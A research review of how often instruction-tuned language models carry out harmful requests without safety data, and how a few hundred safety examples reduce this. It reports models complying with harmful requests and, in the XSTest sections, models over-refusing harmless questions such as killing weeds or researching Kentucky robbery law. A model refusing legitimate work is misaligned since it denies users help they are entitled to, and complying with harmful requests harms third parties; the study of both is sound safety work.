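# How harmful instruction-tuned models are without safety data, and why a little safety data changes them

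## Instruction tuning, safety data and how harmful answers are counted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers usually build one in stages. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Later stages train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Unless those stages include some examples of declining requests, the finished model will often carry out harmful tasks too.

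A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, since web pages contain both. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe this as a gap between what pretraining optimises and what people want from the model. The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it follows instructions.

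The training lowers a single number, the loss. For $m$ pairs, each with an instruction $x_i$ and a response $a_i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, a_{i,<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of the $i$-th response. The second form follows from the first because the model writes one token at a time: the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the tokens already written. A response token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. One with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training shifts the weights so that the tokens of the model responses in the data become likelier. The tokens of the instruction add nothing to the sum and serve only as the condition.

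This formula doesn't take into account what a response might be used for. If every pair in the data shows a task and its completion, then completing the task lowers the loss, and a request for a fraudulent email looks much like a request for a cover letter. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it becomes to get harmful content out of it. The argument is sound as far as the loss goes, but it leaves open what habits the base model brings from pretraining, some of which could favour refusal.

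A safety example is a training pair in which the instruction is harmful and the response refuses it or answers in some other safe way. One pair in the data of Bianchi and colleagues has the instruction "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The response apologises, explains that it cannot give information that goes against the law, and offers help with something legal. Training uses the same loss for this pair as for any other, so it makes the apology more likely given that request. Training that includes such pairs, alone or mixed with general instructions, is called safety tuning. A general training set can also contain refusals that nobody meant to include, for instance when it consists of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. These refusals are incidental safety data.

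### From answers to a rate

To measure how harmful a model is, researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to it, collect its answers, and have a judge label each one. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even where the "attack" is a plain question. With $N$ requests it is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\text{answer}_i, \text{request}_i)$$

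where $c$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer carries out the request and 0 if not. The baseline harmfulness of a model is its rate before anyone adds safety examples. It matters a great deal how the requests are worded. A direct request states the harmful aim openly, while a disguised request wraps the same aim in a story, a role or some other framing meant to get it past a refusal.

This research often uses three collections of requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours in areas from cybercrime to harassment, of which 400 are text-only and 110 involve images. HEx-PHI (Qi and colleagues) has 330 requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast.

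XSTest tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill", although the user only wants to stop a computer program. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so a high rate is good on harmful requests but bad on harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues also separate full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only in part.

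The refusal rate and the harmfulness rate on the same harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because an answer can fail to refuse and still contain nothing harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) therefore asks the judge separately whether each answer declines or deflects and whether it gives operationally useful harmful content.

### How judges err

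The cheapest way to judge answers is to search them for set phrases. A script counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as harmful otherwise. Qi and colleagues compared a list of 49 such phrases with other methods and found errors in both directions. When asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that reviewed the evidence and found no link, but the search marked it as harmful because it contained none of the phrases. In another answer, the model gave instructions for knocking a website offline, then added that such attacks are illegal and unethical. Because "illegal" and "unethical" were on the list, the search counted the answer as safe. Röttger and colleagues describe a reply about disposing of a dead pet that counts as a refusal because it begins "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

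Mazeika and colleagues found that phrase search agreed with human labels on about 70% of answers, but on only 45% of those that open with a refusal and then comply with the harmful request anyway. Letting models write more or fewer tokens changed the phrase-search rate by up to 30%, presumably because a longer answer has more room for a phrase on the list. Rates from early papers that used this method at different answer lengths are therefore nearly impossible to compare.

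A trained classifier is a second model that has learned from labelled examples to sort answers into safe and unsafe. It is weakest when what it learned to detect differs from what the test contains. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) collected 3,000 answers to 100 plainly dangerous prompts, had people label them all, and ran five automatic filters on them. The Perspective API, a tool for spotting toxic language, correctly labelled 86% of the safe answers but only 18% of the unsafe ones. An unsafe answer, such as a guide to fraud, can be polite and contain no toxic language. The tool's overall accuracy was 72%, lower than the roughly 80% that a filter would have scored by approving everything, since about four in five answers were safe. Meta's LlamaGuard, which was designed for conversations with chatbots, correctly labelled all the safe answers about suicide, self-harm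 and eating disorders, but only 1% of the unsafe ones.

Bianchi and colleagues trained a classifier only on conversations in which people were trying to provoke harmful output, and it gave high harm scores to harmless answers to everyday instructions. Adding 2,000 ordinary helpful examples to its training data largely fixed this. Classifiers fitted closely to the test do better. The one that Mazeika and colleagues built for HarmBench agreed with human labels on 93% of answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) instead combines three classifiers and counts an answer as unsafe when at least two label it unsafe, which helps to the extent that their mistakes differ.

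Most large evaluations now use a general language model as the judge, with a prompt that explains what to look for. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a five-point scale, and defined the harmfulness rate as the share of answers scoring 5. An answer that contains clearly prohibited content but does not fully fulfill the request scores 4, so it does not count toward the rate. They checked the judge against people using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.54 on the full scale and 0.79 when answers were classified only as harmful or not.

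A judge that agrees with human labels on most answers can still make errors that fall mostly in one direction, and that direction varies between studies. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a prompted judge matched human labels on 93% of 200 answers, but 13 of its 14 mistakes were unsafe answers marked as safe. In *SARSteer* (2025), which examined 500 answers from models that take audio input, the judge marked 43 safe answers as unsafe and only 3 unsafe answers as safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then discussed the topic harmlessly by explaining the danger or suggesting a legal alternative. Because the first judge undercounts harmful answers and the second overcounts them, no standard correction can be applied to published rates.

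Comparing two models under the same judge is safer, though the judge's errors may still depend on which model wrote the answer. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 0.24. This is a particular problem for research on safety tuning, because safety examples change a model's tone as well as its content, and the judge may be reacting partly to the tone. Agreement between judges can also differ by model. *Beyond Creed* (2026) used two prompted judges and reported a kappa between them of 0.81 on answers from a Llama model and 0.58 on answers from a Qwen model. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) adds that judges can give different verdicts on repeated runs of the same task, and that judges that agree closely with humans may still be influenced by surface features such as tone.

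When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as a prompted judge, it declined to classify eleven of the most unsafe answers, apparently because of its own safety training, and they counted those answers as compliance. Defining harm in the prompt may also have less effect than expected. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change a verdict when the definition differed from the one they had learned in training.

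Harmful answers are harder to count when the requests are disguised. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several trained judges with human labels on answers to attacks and found that the judges' accuracy was not far above chance. The sample was difficult, however, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore casts more doubt on harm rates from attack research than on rates from direct requests.

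All these comparisons use human annotators as the standard, but annotators are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In Vidgen and colleagues' study, three trained annotators gave the same label to 92% of the answers. Four co-authors from the Qi team, scoring on the five-point scale, reached a kappa of 0.61 before discussing their differences and 0.71 afterwards. Some apparent judge error is therefore ordinary disagreement about borderline answers.

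Written rules reduce that disagreement, but different teams write different rules, and the rules differ most on incoherent or useless answers. A phrase search counts gibberish as harmful because it contains no apology. Vidgen and colleagues labelled garbled or irrelevant answers as not unsafe. In response to a request for bomb-making instructions, one model only advised mixing a few chemicals, and they gave that reply the same label. Mazeika and colleagues also don't count vague or very short answers as harmful, but they do count a clear attempt that contains mistakes, such as malicious code that would not run, because they want to measure safety training separately from ability. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives a vague answer the same label as a refusal. The rubric in *Beyond Creed* applies the word "refuse" to any answer without actionable help, so a useless answer counts as a refusal.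 Röttger and colleagues, who were interested in refusals, treat any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant.

The same muddled answer can therefore raise the harmfulness rate in one paper and the refusal rate in another. Small models and base models give more muddled answers than large tuned ones, so a low harmfulness rate for a small or base model may mean only that it writes badly.

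### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a rate from a small set of requests is an estimate. Bianchi and colleagues, in their work on adding safety examples to general instructions, counted 44 unsafe answers out of 50 for one model and 24 out of 50 for another, or 88% and 48%. A different 50 requests of the same kind would have given somewhat different figures. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how different. For an observed share $\hat p$ out of $n$ answers, its ends are

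$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 44 out of 50 this gives a range from about 76% to 94%, and for 24 out of 50 a range from about 35% to 61%. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance in the choice of requests is a poor explanation for the gap between the models. A gap of ten points would be another matter. At a rate near 50%, the interval runs from about 40% to 60% with 100 requests, and from about 45% to 55% with the 330 of HEx-PHI.

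The interval is calculated as if every label were correct, and testing more requests does not remove a judge's errors. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of unsafe answers and 88% of safe ones, as the best of the five filters tested by Vidgen and colleagues did. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is $r$, the judge's measured rate will average $0.95r + 0.12(1-r)$. A true rate of 88% then comes out as 85%, which is a small difference, but a true rate of 2% comes out as 14%, mostly because of false alarms. Automatic judges are therefore least reliable, in relative terms, on models that are already fairly safe, which are the models on which researchers try to detect the effect of a few hundred more safety examples.

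## The experiment that added safety examples to Alpaca

By the summer of 2023, OpenAI and Meta had trained ChatGPT and Llama 2 to decline many harmful requests, but neither company had released the data it used. Outside researchers therefore couldn't vary the amount of safety data and measure the result. Bianchi and colleagues built a small, open safety dataset to make this possible. They published the study in September 2023 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Other teams have since reused the dataset and tested the study's conclusion on other models.

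The study used Meta's LLaMA and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon, which both came out in the first half of 2023 and are far weaker than current models. The rates it reports therefore don't describe anything in wide use today. The comparison is still useful because the trained models differ almost only in the number of safety examples.

The general data came from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. Bianchi and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs at random from a cleaned version and added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They trained two sizes of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and a Falcon model with 7 billion. Results were similar across the three, so the main text covers only LLaMA 7B. For the 13-billion model, they plot results for only 0, 100, 500 and 1,500 safety examples.

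### Writing the safety examples

Anthropic had already released two large collections of harmful requests, but the responses in them made poor training material. In the red-team set, crowdworkers tried to get a chatbot to produce harmful content, and it often did. Anthropic advises against training chatbots on these conversations. In the other set, HH-RLHF, many responses dodge the request. When a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a shop, for example, the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing from shops.

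Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7b-chat, whose training data included HH-RLHF, to see how such evasive responses affect a model. It declined many malicious instructions, but often by replying that it did not understand them. Its answers averaged 1.65 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA 7B trained with 500 of the new safety examples.

The researchers took only the requests from the red-team set, picking 2,000 questions at random, and had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, write a safe response to each. They reviewed the responses by hand, and most were refusals. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5-turbo for safety, so a count of a few hundred safety examples leaves out the work that went into that earlier training.

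GPT-3.5-turbo also turned each question into an instruction. "How do I break into a house?" became the request quoted earlier for a step-by-step guide. The prompt for this step included a few examples, one of which turned "Is drinking cool?" into "List reasons why drinking is cool." A person can answer no to the question, but following the instruction means treating the claim as true and supporting it.

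The finished set contains more than refusals of harmful instructions. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort the 2,483 pairs in the released version by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response refused. Some pairs give ordinary help with a harmless instruction, such as a request to demonstrate cooking. Others refuse a harmless instruction. In one, the user asks for research on the laws about store robberies in Kentucky, and the response refuses because robbery is a serious crime and recommends making a living legally. A pair like that trains the model to refuse a legitimate request because of a word in it.

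### Training on the mixture

With $n$ safety examples, the safety share of the training data is

$$\frac{n}{20{,}000 + n}$$

which gives 0.5% for 100 examples, 2.4% for 500, 4.8% for 1,000 and 9.1% for 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues sum up their finding in the abstract as the effect of adding "just 3%" of safety examples, or a few hundred. A share of exactly 3% would take about 620 examples, an amount they did not try. It lies between the 500 and 1,000 that they found sufficient for a large improvement, so the 3% is best read as a rounded description of the lower end of that range.

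The amount of general data stayed fixed, so the number of safety examples and their share of the mixture always rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The results don't show whether 500 safety examples would do as much when mixed into 200,000 general instructions, where they would make up only 0.25% of the data. Pham and colleagues, who also used 20,000 general pairs, raise the same doubt about their own work.

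Bianchi and colleagues did not retrain all the weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights as they are and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix $W$, the trained model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. A small $r$ keeps the number of new values low and limits how complicated the correction can be. They set $r$ to 4 and $\alpha$ to 16, and in LLaMA they corrected only two kinds of matrix, the query and value matrices, which help determine what the model takes from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, and in each layer both matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096. The correction therefore has $32 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4{,}096$ values, or about 2.1 million, roughly 0.03% of the size of the model. General instruction following and refusal both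 had to fit into it.

Training ran for four epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 pairs, which made roughly 625 updates to the correction. With 100 safety examples in the mixture, an average batch contained fewer than one; with 500, about three; and with 2,000, about twelve. Every pair, including the safety examples, used a template with the instruction to write a response that "appropriately completes the request", so the refusals conflicted with that instruction as well as with the other pairs.

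During training, the team saved the model at intervals and kept the version with the lowest loss on 500 held-out pairs. They drew those pairs at random from the training mixture, so when the mixture included 500 safety examples, only about 12 of the held-out pairs would concern safety. The team therefore chose versions almost entirely by their loss on ordinary instructions, not by how safe they looked.

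### Before any safety examples

The test requests were short and direct. The most important set has 100 malicious instructions averaging nine words, such as a request for illegal ways to make money. The team generated them with GPT-3 using a method similar to Alpaca's, then checked and edited them by hand. The test instructions therefore resemble the training instructions in style, which probably helped the effects of training carry over.

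Four more sets cover other kinds of harm. One has 178 instructions to justify hateful statements, and another has 40 on controversial topics such as vaccination and immigration. A third has 100 instructions to explain dangerous advice, such as pushing a potato into a car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. The last has 100 questions from HH-RLHF, a few of which are negative rather than harmful, such as why the television series *Breaking Bad* is bad.

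The 44 unsafe answers out of 50 mentioned earlier came from LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca alone, when it was given the first 50 malicious instructions. This rate is the experiment's baseline for harmfulness, and the only one in the study based on people reading this model's answers one by one.

The lower count, 24 out of 50, came from Guanaco, a LLaMA-based model that another team had trained on part of Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that Open Assistant must contain some refusals, and that even incidental safety data makes a model safer. They inferred this from Guanaco's behavior and did not count refusals in the data. Guanaco also had different general training data and ran with a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

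Guanaco still had serious failures, including suggesting how to plan a terrorist attack and scam people, and writing lists of racist jokes. Many times it warned that something might be illegal, such as buying a gun without a licence, and then suggested ways to do it anyway. The incidental refusals in its training data seem to have taught it to give warnings more reliably than to refuse.

Bianchi and colleagues turned the hateful and controversial instructions into opinion questions by removing the command and putting "Do you think that" in front of what was left. The models answered no when asked whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, but gave a reason why it is one when instructed to write one. The model trained only on Alpaca, without safety examples, also gave safe answers to the opinion questions and unsafe ones to the instructions.

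LLaMA could already disagree with a hateful claim when the prompt began with "Do you think that", so the safety examples did not add that ability. One explanation is that the model represents the claim as objectionable and that training on instructions overrides this. A more modest one is that web text often follows "Do you think that" and an extreme claim with a denial, and the model has learned that pattern without linking it to how it should respond when someone asks for the content. The contrast between opinion questions and instructions does not show which explanation is right. It also rests on a single opening phrase, and an opinion question is easier to answer safely because "no" is a complete answer, while an instruction to write an argument has no safe response that is as short and natural.

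### How far the harm fell

To score thousands of answers, Bianchi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the ratings, from 0 to 4, that crowdworkers had given the red-team conversations. Average harm by this measure began to fall with as few as 100 safety examples, and the team judged 500 to 1,000 enough to reduce it substantially. Falcon 7B and LLaMA 13B showed the same pattern.

The score is harder to interpret than a harmfulness rate. LLaMA 7B's average of 1.22 with 500 safety examples could come from a few very harmful answers or many mildly harmful ones. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper that used the same scale, explains that workers rated their own success in getting the model to produce something harmful, and warns that different workers may have used the scale differently. Those workers also rated whole conversations, while Bianchi and colleagues scored single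 answers.

The classifier's training questions also overlap with the safety examples, since both come from the red-team set. Bianchi and colleagues argue that this should not matter because the test requests come from elsewhere. That rules out the classifier having memorised the test. The sensitivity to tone described earlier remains a concern, because the classifier learned what a low rating looks like from the same kind of request that the tuned models learned to refuse. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) adds to this concern. It reports that a score of the same type ranked models differently from direct comparisons between their answers, and the score may have favoured evasive answers.

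The first classifier mistook helpfulness for harm, so some of the measured drop in harmfulness could have come from answers that were less helpful but no less harmful. The retrained classifier measured the same drop on malicious instructions, which makes this explanation unlikely.

The team also scored the answers with OpenAI's content moderation tool, which rates a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories. They kept the highest score for each answer, and these scores fell too. The tool's main categories are hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it may miss politely worded harm, as the Perspective API did. As Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge, an OpenAI tool may also be biased when it grades models trained on text that OpenAI models wrote.

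Two of the researchers also compared answers by hand to 50 malicious instructions, without knowing which model had written which answer. They compared the Alpaca-only model with the models trained on 500 and 2,000 safety examples, and overall they preferred the safety-tuned models. But the preferred answer could still be unsafe, and the paper gives no count of unsafe answers from the tuned models to compare with the 44 out of 50. A chart in the appendix plots the share of safe answers but doesn't give the numbers. The study therefore provides good evidence that adding safety examples made the model less harmful, but it leaves the rate of harmful answers after training uncertain.

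Bianchi and colleagues also didn't report training any model more than once, although two runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up with different safety scores. The error bars in the charts show only how much one trained model's scores vary between test requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to study variation between runs, which it treats as a problem to solve before anyone can judge a remedy.

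The near-repetition by Pham and colleagues removes much of this worry. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca pairs plus examples from the same safety set, with ten random draws for each number of safety examples. The average harm score on a new set of 700 requests fell from 2.37 with no safety data to 0.64 with 500 examples, give or take 0.04. That fall is far too large to blame on an unlucky draw. On requests with added attack techniques, from a test called SALAD-Bench, the share of answers that a different judge rated unsafe fell from an estimated 58% to about 9%. For a later Llama model trained on Alpaca, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports 2.75% unsafe answers with 600 safety examples and 0.70% with 1,800.

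### General ability

Bianchi and colleagues used four standard tests to check whether safety training made the model worse at other tasks. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, OpenBookQA asks multiple-choice questions on elementary science, and PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task makes sense. On AlpacaEval, ChatGPT compares the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. They used only the first 300 AlpacaEval instructions to save money. These are the results for LLaMA 7B.

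| Safety examples | Share of mixture | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.22 | 34.6 | 79.71 | 31.83 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.25 | 34.6 | 79.76 | 33.50 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

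On the three multiple-choice tests, no safety-tuned model scored more than 0.6 points below the Alpaca-only model. AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 30.17% to 34.17%, and the model with no safety data had the lowest. With 300 instructions and a win rate of about a third, sampling error is around five points either way, so the apparent gain from safety data could be due to chance. Falcon 7B was equally steady, scoring 74.65 on BoolQ without safety data and between 74.98 and 75.35 with it.

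A reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, gave similar results. On the safety test sets, it usually scored the safety-tuned models' answers higher. On 50 ordinary Alpaca instructions, it scored the Alpaca-only model's answers higher only slightly more often than chance.

The multiple-choice results show that the model kept its knowledge, but they cannot show whether it tends to refuse. The scoring software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so the model never writes an answer that could be a refusal. AlpacaEval does use written answers, but few of its instructions sound dangerous. A model could therefore become much too ready to refuse and still score almost as well on all four tests.

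### Refusing to help kill weeds

The drawback appeared on XSTest, the set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 prompts from an early version, ten of each of five types. The first type contains a word with two meanings (where to shoot a photo), the second uses a figure of speech (killing time), and the third applies a violent verb to an acceptable target (weeds in a garden). The last two types concern discrimination that makes no sense, either because the group is absurd (why black olives are weaker than men) or because the claim is (why gay people cannot travel through time).

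Over-refusal grew with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B wrongly refused more than half of the 50 prompts. When the researchers compared responses to these prompts by hand, they often preferred those of the Alpaca-only model because it answered. All the models still responded to general instructions, so the over-refusal mostly affected requests that sound dangerous.

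Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate. If the model refused 26 of them, the 95% interval would run from about 39% to 65%. With ten prompts of each type, the test also provides little evidence about which kind of resemblance causes the most refusals. Even a 39% refusal rate would be a serious fault in a product, though, and the rise in refusals with more safety data is less likely to be due to chance than any single point on the chart.

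Röttger and colleagues attribute this kind of error to lexical overfitting, in which a model becomes too sensitive to particular words. The training data fits that explanation. Nearly every time a word like "kill" appears in the safety examples, a refusal follows, and the general instructions may include few harmless uses of the same word. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their set lacked harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers. The Kentucky robbery example points to a second cause. Some of the safety examples contained wrong refusals, which the model was trained to copy.

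Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples already cut harm substantially and brought most of the benefit. It took many more to make the models refuse this many safe requests. Later work has looked for ways to make models refuse harmful requests without also refusing safe ones.

### Requests in another form

Bianchi and colleagues had each red-team request both as a question and as an instruction, so they could test whether the form mattered. They trained LLaMA 7B on safety examples phrased as questions, on the same examples phrased as instructions, and on an even mixture of the two. Training on questions helped, but the resulting models complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on instructions. Models trained on the mixture also gave relatively safe answers, even though they saw only half as many examples phrased as instructions.

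The harmful subject matter was the same in all three cases, so the wording must explain the difference. The model seems to have learned something narrower than refusing to help with burglary, since the form of the request affected its response. A likely reason is that the general data, Alpaca, consists largely of instructions, nearly all followed by a completed task. When the refusals follow only questions, the model can lower its loss partly by treating questions with caution and still completing instructions. If refusals also follow instructions, this no longer works as well, and the model has to rely more on what the request is about. Bianchi and colleagues caution that they tried only a few ways of phrasing each request, so the result shows that form can matter but not how much it matters in general.

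Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, found a similar gap between tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which already had safety training from their developers, on 200 of the safety examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples of a single task. Hardly any of these models wrote harmful text on request, whether or not the safety examples were added. But after fine-tuning on translation, Llama 3.1 answered 98% of requests to translate harmful material, with or without the safety examples. After fine-tuning on summaries of scientific papers, the safety examples cut that figure from 43% to 2%.

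The protection therefore depended on what else the model was learning. Safety examples about writing carried over to translation when the model wasn't also being trained to translate, but failed when 1,000 training pairs taught it to translate whatever it received. The pattern was similar but weaker for requests to classify harmful statements. Adding safety examples reduced compliance from 69% to 9% when the model was also trained on summaries, and from 91% to 53% when it was also trained on translation. Each figure comes from around 50 requests, but the differences are too large to be explained by the small sample.

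Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not disguised ones, because direct requests are the most common and anyone can make them. They expected skilled attackers to find ways around the safety training. The SALAD-Bench figures from Pham and colleagues suggest that the same examples can give some protection when attack techniques are added to requests. However, those figures come from a fixed list of prompts, and an attacker who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again.

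## Baseline rates across instruction-tuned models

LLaMA trained on Alpaca gave 44 unsafe answers out of 50, but this is one measurement, on one base model with one set of general data. Most other models whose developers added little or no safety data carried out between a quarter and four-fifths of plainly harmful requests, and a few carried out far fewer.

The widest early comparison is SimpleSafetyTests. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Vidgen and colleagues put its 100 requests to 15 models, 11 of them open (anyone could download the weights) and 4 closed. The requests cover five areas, with 20 in each: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Half are questions and half are instructions. The team wrote them to be so severe that almost any application should refuse them.

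Open models gave unsafe answers 27% of the time on average, and closed models 2%. These figures combine two runs, one with a safety system prompt and one without. Without the prompt, the averages were about 33% and 3%. Llama 2 13B is open but gave no unsafe answers, so openness alone does not explain the gap. Meta had put it through several rounds of safety tuning, while many of the other open models had no safeguards.

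A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The one in this study, written by Mistral AI for its own model, tells the model to respond with care and respect and to avoid harmful content. It lowered the average rate across all 15 models from 25% to 16%. Wizard-Mega, a LLaMA-based model, fell from 50% to 15%, and Mistral 7B fell from nearly half to 10%. Dolly v2, from Databricks, rose from 69% to 73%, the highest rate in the study, though a four-point rise on 100 requests may be chance.

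*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a similar effect in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before any safety patch, they gave harmful answers to 68–70% of requests, and a safety prompt reduced this to 28–57%. A prompt of a few sentences cannot teach a model what fraud is, so the models must already have been able to give safe answers, even though they often didn't by default.

### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

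Some of the open models had incidentally learned from safety data. Developers often took general training data from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, including its refusals.

Comparing Vicuna and Wizard-Mega gives a rough test of how much refusals in the training data matter. Both are 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Vicuna's developers took no explicit steps to make it safe, while Wizard-Mega's developers removed refusals and responses with phrases such as "As an AI language model" from their data. On SimpleSafetyTests without a system prompt, Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 24% of requests (95% interval 17% to 33%) and Wizard-Mega to 50% (40% to 60%). The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the difference.

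Something other than the refusals might explain the gap between Vicuna and Wizard-Mega, however, because Wizard-Mega was also trained on two other datasets. Other training details can matter as well. Hugging Face trained two Zephyr models from Mistral 7B on the same datasets, and says it removed the alignment already built into that data. The two models differ only in details such as the number of epochs, yet one gave unsafe answers 9% of the time and the other 36%, a gap as large as the one between Vicuna and Wizard-Mega. A controlled comparison on Tulu 2, a general instruction dataset, gives stronger evidence that refusals matter, because removing them raised the harmfulness rate on HarmBench from 20.8% to 59.1%.

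Incidental refusals protect a model only against the requests they happen to cover. Guanaco seems to have learned some refusals from the Open Assistant conversations. But the Open Assistant community also trained a model on its own examples, and 60% of that model's answers in SimpleSafetyTests were still unsafe.

Instruction-tuning data still often includes conversations with ChatGPT. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training Llama 3.1 models, takes most of its varied chat data from WildChat, a collection of such conversations, and also adds safety data. "No safety data" may therefore mean only that a model's developers added none on purpose.

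### Newer base models

Few studies cleanly measure how often newer base models tuned on general instructions alone give unsafe answers, because studies tend to report rates after adding safety examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* comes close to measuring this baseline. It started with Llama 3.1 8B trained on all 52,000 Alpaca pairs, with no safety alignment. After further training on 2,400 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model gave unsafe answers 27.4% of the time on average over six sets of requests. The rate before this further training was probably higher, because the extra data taught some caution: a language model wrote the responses to the harmless requests, with instructions to warn about risks and decline any harmful part.

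Released chat models also offer evidence, although their developers rarely disclose the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested four of them on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two collections of direct harmful requests. Mistral 7B v0.3 complied with 69% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 13% and 25%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 7% or below on both. Mistral AI had described an earlier version of its model as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms. If it trained v0.3 the same way, 69% and 78% are close to baseline rates for a 2024 model.

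Kim and Kim also tuned the Mistral base model on 1,024 Alpaca pairs and 256 safety examples with ordinary refusals. The tuned model complied with 1% of AdvBench requests and none from MaliciousInstruct. Since the same base model could learn to refuse these requests, the high compliance rates of Mistral's own chat model came from its later training.

One newer model seems to show that the baseline rate of harmful responses can be low. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a cybersecurity assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), it had no dedicated safety alignment beyond basic instruction tuning, yet it responded safely to 92% of 400 HarmBench requests. The report also says the developers followed standard practices to provide a baseline level of alignment, so the training data may have included refusals.

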